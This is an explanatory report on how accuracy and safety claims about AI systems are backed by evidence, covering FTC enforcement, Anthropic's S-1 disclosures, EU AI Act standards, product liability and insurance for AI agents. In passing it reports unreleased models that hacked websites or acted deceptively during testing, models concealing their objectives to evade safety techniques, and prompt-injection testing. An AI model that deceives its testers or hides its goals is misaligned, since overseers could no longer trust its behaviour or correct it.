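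Disclosing the definition makes these choices visible, but a well-defined measure can still miss important errors. A hallucination rate may not count omissions, such as a summary that doesn't mention a patient's allergy. A vendor could then lower its rate by making summaries shorter and vaguer. The rate also depends on whether the vendor counts errors before or after a doctor corrects the draft, and on how many errors its reviewers miss.

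### 98% on the label and 53% in the test

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that independent testing, included in the FTC's case against the company, found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. At that rate, the tool would misjudge about 470 of 1,000 texts, close to the 500 expected from flipping a coin. The advertised rate implies 20 mistakes.

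The tool's training data explains much of the gap. Workado claimed to have trained it on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the FTC's complaint alleged the tool was trained only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. A detector can do very well on abstracts and still fail on the blog posts and essays that most customers want to check. An accuracy figure therefore needs a description of the test material as well as a definition.

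The FTC approved its final order on August 28, 2025. Any claim Workado makes about how well its detector works must not be misleading, and the company must have "competent and reliable evidence" for it. Workado must have that evidence when it first makes a claim and, in the order's words as quoted by CyberScoop, "each time such representation is made thereafter". A test of last year's version might not support this year's advertisement if the product or the text it has to classify has changed. Workado must also keep its evidence, notify customers of the settlement and, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, send the FTC compliance reports every year for four years.

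The order does not prescribe a sample size or test set. It requires evidence that reflects, where appropriate, the expertise of professionals in the field, but AI testing has few settled professional standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects that companies will need information about both testing and training, and says the standards are still developing. For now, even a careful company can't be sure its tests will satisfy the FTC.

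The immediate penalties for being caught are also light. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. It can seek fines if the company later breaks an order, and in 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation. Until then, the main consequences are legal fees, bad publicity and having to tell customers.

False claims also harm honest competitors, however. When the FTC proposed the order, Chris Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI companies to reach customers. This is an example of Akerlof's lemons problem, in which sellers of good products lose business because buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

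In December 2025 the FTC set aside one of its earlier AI orders, a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews. The Trump administration had told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to review past orders that might burden innovation. The Rytr case was about users who might post fake reviews, not a false performance figure. The FTC finalised the Workado order five weeks after the plan came out, so the change in policy doesn't seem to extend to accuracy claims.

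### From accuracy claims to safety incidents

The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it can use to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during testing.

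*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Together, these records let investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, which outsiders can seldom do for an AI developer.

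On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation has not established that Anthropic deceived anyone. Political motives could also weaken the investigation's value as an incentive, because companies that believe regulators choose targets for political reasons have less reason to think that good evidence will protect them. Anthropic, which has been in a legal dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models, warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

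The attorneys general of eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI in October for allegedly misleading users about the safety of ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had earlier agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. State enforcement at that scale could affect the decisions of even the largest developers, unlike the penalties in the Texas case.

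### Safety statements that investors can sue over

A company that sells shares to the public takes on a stricter duty. It must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the S-1 misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company lied. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

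The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on its accuracy, so much of the pressure to keep it truthful comes from the threat of lawsuits. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November. If investors discovered a serious misstatement and the price fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

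*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how well they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result".

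The company revised its wording as the share sale approached. In an amendment on November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By November 10, it stated in its filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Securities law gives companies a reason to make such updates promptly, because US courts have held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the risk has already materialised.

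But an investor can't learn from a warning that something "may decline" how often Anthropic's tests catch a misaligned model, or how that rate has changed. Securities law rewards this vagueness to some extent, because a broad warning helps protect a company later accused of hiding a risk, while a precise detection rate is one more statement that could turn out to be untrue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that even the warnings play down the danger. The law also serves people who buy shares, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else.

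### When silence is the safest claim

Pieces and Workado could both comply with their settlements by no longer advertising accuracy figures. A vendor can also replace "98% accurate" with "industry-leading", since US law generally treats vague boasts as puffery that needs no proof. Critics of these penalties can therefore argue that they encourage companies to publish no figures at all.

Whether that happens depends on what honest companies stand to lose. Suppose that advertising a good accuracy figure brings a vendor 100 in extra profit and proper testing costs 60. The table shows the vendor's gain or loss from each choice as more conditions apply.

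| Conditions | Invent a figure | Test and publish | Publish nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Inventing a figure carries an expected penalty of 120 | −20 | 40 | 0 |
| Honest publishers also expect to lose 50 in legal disputes | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| Buyers also turn away silent vendors, costing them 30 | −20 | −10 | −30 |

Without penalties, inventing a figure is the most profitable choice. A penalty that applies only to false claims makes honest testing the best option, so critics are wrong to assume that enforcement always leads to silence. Silence is the best option in the third row, where honest vendors also expect costly disputes. That expectation is realistic while nobody knows exactly what counts as competent and reliable evidence for an AI system. Clearer testing standards would reduce the cost of disputes, and so could the auditor option in the Texas settlement,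 if regulators accepted an auditor's findings.

In the last row, testing and publishing is again the best choice, despite the remaining risk of disputes, because publishing nothing now costs more. Hospitals could raise that cost by refusing to buy from vendors without a defined error rate. Legislators could raise it by requiring companies to publish one, as the EU has done for some high-risk systems. Such a law would need to specify which tests to run, so that companies couldn't avoid bad results by testing less.

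## The EU AI Act: declared accuracy and technical standards

A US company can avoid a case over a false accuracy figure by not publishing one. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require sellers of "high-risk" AI systems to test them, declare their accuracy and keep the test records for inspection. These duties start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

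The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses: sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Authorities can also take the system off the market, which may cost the company more than the fine.

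### What the seller must measure

Article 15 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity includes resisting attackers who tamper with the training data. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't define "appropriate", but it requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

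More detailed evidence goes into a technical file. Annex IV of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, requires the metrics, information about the test data, signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the file for ten years and give it to regulators on request, but doesn't have to show it to customers.

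After the sale, the provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the provider may have to report discrimination as well as injury.

### Who checks the evidence

For most stand-alone systems, including recruitment tools, the provider assesses its own compliance. It reviews the technical file and its quality management system (its internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping), signs a declaration that the AI system complies, and attaches the CE mark. A regulator may inspect the file later, but nobody outside the company has to see it before the sale.

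The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise they must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do such checks. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body.

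### A recruitment tool, from legal duty to declared figure

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. To test it, the vendor asks experienced recruiters to judge 1,000 old applications, and they find 200 suitable and 800 unsuitable. The software recommends 140 of the suitable applicants and 60 of the unsuitable ones.

The tool agrees with the recruiters on 140 + 740 = 880 applications, so the vendor could declare it 88% accurate. But a program that rejected everyone would be 80% accurate. The tool rejects 60 of the 200 suitable applicants, a miss rate of 30%, which matters more to people looking for work than its overall accuracy. Article 15 requires the vendor to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" but doesn't specify which ones are relevant.

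Article 9 requires the vendor to set its thresholds before testing, so it can't fit them to the results, but the vendor still chooses them. This tool would pass a requirement of at least 85% accuracy but fail a requirement to miss no more than 20% of suitable applicants.

The vendor also decides how strict the tool is. If a more lenient setting recommended 180 suitable and 220 unsuitable applicants, the miss rate would fall to 10%, but accuracy would fall to 76%. A vendor that wanted a high accuracy figure in its instructions would choose the stricter setting, which rejects three times as many suitable applicants.

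An average can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 150 of the 200 suitable applicants are under 50 years old and the rest are older. If the tool misses 36 of the younger applicants and 24 of the older ones, its miss rates are 24% and 48%. The technical file must cover accuracy for such groups, but the instructions have to include it only "when appropriate". Because the test includes only 50 older applicants, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 62%, and the Act doesn't expressly require the vendor to state that range.

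| Step | What the Act requires | What the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Relevant to the system's purpose | Overall accuracy, miss rate or something else |
| Test data | Relevant and sufficiently representative | How many applications, and who judges suitability |
| Threshold | Appropriate, and set before testing | The number |
| Declared figure | Accuracy level and metric | Whether to add a margin of error |

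The choice of judges matters because the 88% measures agreement with recruiters, who may share the tool's biases. Comparing the tool's recommendations with later job performance would be more informative, but employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Monitoring after the sale also misses wrongly rejected applicants unless employers have someone read a sample of the rejected applications.

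### Why the standard decides what gets measured

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle many of these questions. The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the matching legal duty (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Companies may use another method, but then they must show that it satisfies the law.

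Most companies will prefer the safer route, so the standard will largely determine what they test. If an accuracy standard accepted a single overall figure, the recruitment vendor could declare 88% and nothing else. If the standard required miss rates by age, the vendor would have to measure the gap between 24% and 48% and probably fix it. Biometric companies that follow the standards in full also avoid the cost of a notified body.

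The people who write the standards therefore have considerable power, and they do much of their work in private. All ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps publish. The public can comment on drafts at a late stage, though the German edition of the risk management draft costs at least €173.40. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, looked into one about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. On November 27, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

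### The accuracy standard is furthest behind

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October they asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). As of its October 2026 update, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management.

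The accuracy standard is further from completion than it was in February 2026, when a combined draft on accuracy and robustness was about to go to the Commission. The committee has since split that draft into two new projects. On its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN gives August 4, 2026 as the start date for accuracy and lists no draft. DIN shows the same for robustness. The German page for Part 2 of the series is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", although DIN now describes its subject as transparency.

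The table combines these pages with Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Gives a presumption since October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German consultation ended November 11, 2026 |
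| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation ended August 20, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began August 4, 2026; no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began August 4, 2026; no draft listed |
| prEN 18281 | Testing of computer vision | Consultation over; new vote to follow |
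| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation ended July 30, 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Consultation expected from September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Consultation expected from September 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long the others may take. Its consultation closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and a failed vote. The committee then revised the draft, and members approved it. It took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, eight and a half months after the consultation ended, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. At that pace, the consultation on the accuracy standard would have to close by mid-March 2027 for companies to have the standard when the first duties begin. To give them six months to apply it, the consultation would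 have had to close by mid-September 2026, six weeks after the project began. The accuracy standard could move faster if its draft passes the first vote.

### Was the delay justified?

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

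The practical case for waiting is strong. Without standards, the recruitment vendor might pay for a test programme in 2026 and have to redo it when the standard came out. Small firms would suffer most because they can least afford to develop their own methods. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports a Commission estimate that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Telecoms companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were ready.

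Consumer groups objected that people would go without the protections for longer. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, so it estimated the savings but not the harm. Because of the delay, a vendor whose faulty tool rejects a job applicant in 2027 may never have had to measure the tool's miss rate.

Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), explains that a stand-alone system on the market before December 2, 2027 comes under the new duties only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid major changes, possibly including retraining that would make the tool fairer to older applicants.

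The Commission first proposed starting the duties six months after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were ready, with December 2, 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. That would have protected companies from complying without guidance, but it would also have rewarded AI companies for slow drafting, since their employees help write the standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies now have a reason to want the accuracy standard finished, because they will have to declare a figure even if it isn't.

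### Good paperwork and bad performance

Critics worry that companies could fully follow a process standard and still sell poor systems. EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). For example, a vendor whose tool misses 30% of suitable applicants and one whose tool misses 60% could both have a test procedure, follow it and file the results.

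*Article 15*, by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the evidence for compliance into items that an assessor can simply check, such as whether a robustness test report exists, and items that need judgement, such as whether the accuracy threshold suits the system's use. An assessor can check the simple items in an afternoon, but a vendor can satisfy all of them even if its accuracy threshold is unsuitable.

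A process standard gives a company only limited legal protection. The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC confines the presumption of conformity to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". EN 18286 covers the Article 17 duty to have a quality management system, so following it creates no presumption that a tool is accurate enough under Article 15. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a popular international standard for managing AI, creates no presumption of conformity with any part of the Act.

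Process rules also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. An inspector who finds a 48% miss rate in a signed test report can ask why the vendor thought it acceptable. A single pass mark could hardly suit exam scoring, credit and surgery. The planned accuracy standard will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it probably won't set a pass mark for recruitment tools. It could still require vendors to report miss rates, compare them with a simple baseline and state the margin of error, which would make bad performance much harder to hide.

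### General-purpose models

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes what this involves. Before releasing such a model, a developer that signed the code's safety chapter reports its evaluation results to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, and their methods should be rigorous enough for others to reproduce the results. In most cases the developer must also use independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google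 signed, while Meta refused.

Much of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models also concerns process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment under which developers must name the people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The code offers weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard, because following it creates no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for GPAI models.

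Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and test a model itself, so a developer that reports only favorable results risks the Commission finding the unfavorable ones. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When withholding evidence counts against the maker

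The AI Act lets regulators see a company's evidence, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help injured people see it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer of an AI system usually holds the evidence they need.

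Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose and the patient sues. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test reports and logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption, but would usually need good test results.

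A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so this rule alone could reward a manufacturer for never testing. To address this, the directive also requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Once the AI Act's testing duties apply, failing to test could therefore hurt a manufacturer as much as withholding test results. For AI built into products, however, those duties start almost 20 months after the directive does. Until then, victims will have to rely on other safety laws, such as those for medical devices.

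The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool would normally have to sue under other laws.

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. EU courts have long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, so a country that misses the deadline weakens the incentive. Victims there would have to rely on the older national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

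## Insurance for AI agents

A company that may have to pay for harm its AI system causes can pay an insurer a yearly premium to cover some of that cost. The insurer then has a reason to find out how often the system fails. It can test the system or ask for test results, and use them to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. A developer that wants a lower premium can fix the faults and test again. Unlike most people who check AI systems for a living, an insurer also loses money if it accepts bad evidence.

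*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes a precedent from medicine. US insurers and anaesthetists responded to rising premiums by pooling malpractice claims and studying what had gone wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. The anaesthesia death rate fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people see this work as a major reason.

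### How better evidence lowers a premium

In its simplest form, a premium is the expected number of losses, multiplied by the average cost of each, plus a margin for uncertainty. (Real premiums also include the insurer's expenses and profit.)

Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and makes a $5,000 mistake in one of every 10,000, so the expected loss is 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 a year. The insurer doesn't know the true mistake rate and can estimate it only from the developer's test results. If the developer tested 10,000 requests and found one mistake, a 95% Poisson interval, like the one Waymo uses for rare crashes, extends up to 5.6 mistakes per 10,000. If it tested 100,000 and found ten, the interval extends only to 1.8 per 10,000.

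Suppose the insurer's margin is a quarter of the gap between the expected loss and the loss at the top of the interval.

| Test result | Expected loss | Loss at top of interval | Margin | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mistake in 10,000 | $50,000 | $279,000 | $57,000 | $107,000 |
| 10 mistakes in 100,000 | $50,000 | $92,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 mistakes in 100,000, after repairs | $25,000 | $58,000 | $8,000 | $33,000 |

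The agent is equally risky in the first two rows, but the larger test lowers the premium by $47,000. It pays for itself within a year if the extra 90,000 requests cost less than about 50 cents each to run and check. Repairs that halve the error rate then save another $27,000 a year.

### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, is trying to build a business on this idea. It wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, whose software other companies use to build agents that talk to their customers, announced the first such policy for voice agents.

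The AIUC-1 standard has 51 requirements, according to Limebear's article *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* on ElevenLabs' website. They include 130 specific safeguards, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. For example, a company must limit the data its agent can access, keep logs, plan for failures, and tell users they are talking to an AI.

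Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the live system with simulated attacks and mishaps. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a message or document it reads. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The first auditor was the compliance firm Schellman. In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), Schellman stresses that it only assesses companies and doesn't advise them. BSI, the British standards body, now also audits companies' operational controls for AIUC-1.

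The full audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, which helps keep the results current when a developer replaces the model behind an agent.

Customers can now insure against losses caused by AI agents, and ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that provides incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the policy as covering financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the policy applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

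The announcement does not disclose the price, exclusions or maximum payout, or name the "leading insurers" backing the policy. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, but ElevenLabs' limit could be much lower.

### What 5,835 tests can prove

ElevenLabs reports that 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories confirmed its agents' "robustness", but does not report how many tests the agents failed. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, there were about 417 in each category. Even with no failures in a category, the failure rate there could be as high as 3/417, or about 0.7%, by the rule of three. With five failures, the estimated rate would be 1.2% and the true rate could be as high as 2.8%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 in every category would take about 420,000 tests in total, with no failures.

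These limits apply only to situations like the ones AIUC tested. AIUC models its scenarios on documented failures, so agents may still fail in ways nobody has recorded yet. The tests are also deliberately hostile, whereas most callers aren't trying to trick the agent, so an insurer can't estimate losses just by multiplying the failure rate by the number of calls. It also has to estimate how often real callers create such situations and how much each failure would cost, which the tests don't measure.

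The agent AIUC tested may also differ from the agent a customer deploys. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, and its customers choose what each agent knows and which business systems it can use. ElevenLabs estimates that agents on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification, so the customer must do the rest. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, obtained its own certificate in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Even small companies could spare that much engineering time, but a customer still has to check that the certificate covers the agent it plans to use.

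Certified companies receive an audit report with a full breakdown of results, while the public sees a certificate and a badge. Insurance can therefore reward a developer for good evidence without letting anyone else compare its agents with a competitor's.

### AIUC's interest in passing an agent

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser adds that the developer chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. He compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

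AIUC's founders reply that insuring a bad agent would cost them money. How much this discourages AIUC from passing bad agents depends on its share of the losses. Suppose passing a bad agent earns AIUC $50,000 in fees and adds $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC pays 10% of claims and its partner insurers pay the rest, it still gains $30,000 by passing the agent. It would lose money only if it paid more than 25% of claims. The partner insurers have a strong reason to check AIUC's work, but claims that reveal a mistake could take years to arrive.

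In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Kvist says agents that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. Prices aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether safer agents get a discount or how large it is.

### Most insurers are moving away from AI

Few companies have a policy written for AI. Their ordinary business insurance often doesn't mention AI, so it may cover AI losses by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues, in research led by AIUC, estimate that such policies hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think these warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Whatever the share, silent cover gives developers no reason to test,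 because companies pay the same however careful they are.

Insurers are starting to exclude AI from these policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that asked state regulators to let them exclude AI. The regulators approved over 80% of the requests, a figure the news site The Information first reported. Insurers that get approval might not use the exclusion. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to do so.

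Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If an injured warehouse worker alleged that AI had set an unsafe schedule, the employer could lose its cover for that claim even if no AI was involved.

A blanket exclusion also treats good and bad developers alike, so it rewards evidence of safety no more than silent cover does. It could still help indirectly by creating demand for specialist policies that require tests, but the market for those policies is small. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

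### Missing data, hidden information and shared models

Insurers use nine standard tests to decide whether they can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published them in 1982. The tests include whether losses happen at random, how large they can be, whether customers can afford the premium and whether the law permits the cover. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, an insurers' organisation, applies the tests to generative AI.

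According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of the tests, had difficulty with five and passed one. Two of the failed tests concerned the maximum possible loss and the information that customers have but insurers lack. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Jia and colleagues call the ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

Both versions of the third failure reflect a shortage of past claims. Known losses also vary enormously, from the C$812 that a chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so one more very large claim could greatly change the average. Old claims also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year.

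Testing can partly make up for this. It shows how often an agent fails, though not what each failure will cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses by combining records of an agent's behaviour with information about where it works and what its customers stand to lose. Insurers have priced new risks with very little data before. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. Trout adds that AI systems are much cheaper to stress-test than reactors.

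Hidden information about risk is harder for insurers to deal with. Suppose half the companies that want cover are careful, with expected losses of $20,000 a year, and half are careless, with expected losses of $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge $60,000 to break even. If careful companies will pay no more than $30,000, they go without insurance, leaving only careless companies, and the premium rises to $100,000. This is Akerlof's lemons problem, except that here the buyer knows more than the seller. Jia and colleagues found signs of it in a survey of 600 people involved in buying business insurance. Demand was higher among companies that had already suffered severe AI failures.

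A reliable test would let the insurer offer careful companies a price they would accept. But insurers often don't know what AI their customers use. In a 2025 survey cited by CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the London insurance market, found that underwriters (the people who assess and price risks) collected little data on this. Some insurers avoid the problem by covering only companies whose systems they can inspect. AXA XL, for example, sells AI cover to businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

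Insured companies may also become less careful, since someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers call this moral hazard. They can reduce it by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, or by repeating tests during the policy, as AIUC does.

The maximum possible loss is a problem because many companies rely on the same models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It should expect ten losses a year, costing $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, there will be 20 or fewer in more than 99.8% of years, so $20 million is almost always enough to pay them. But if all 1,000 companies use one model, and there is a 1% chance per year of a defect that affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the defect occurs. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs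 to have 50 times as much money available.

Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of these underlying models until they can measure the risk. This exclusion would keep insurers solvent but remove any reward for preventing the failures that could do the most damage. An agent's developer can add and test safeguards, but only the model provider can repair the model.

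### When a measured result triggers payment

The German reinsurer Munich Re avoids some of these problems by insuring a system's performance. It has sold this cover, called aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for a measure such as accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. Jia and colleagues explain that Munich Re's experts examine the system first, that its error rate helps set the price, and that some versions pay without any legal claim.

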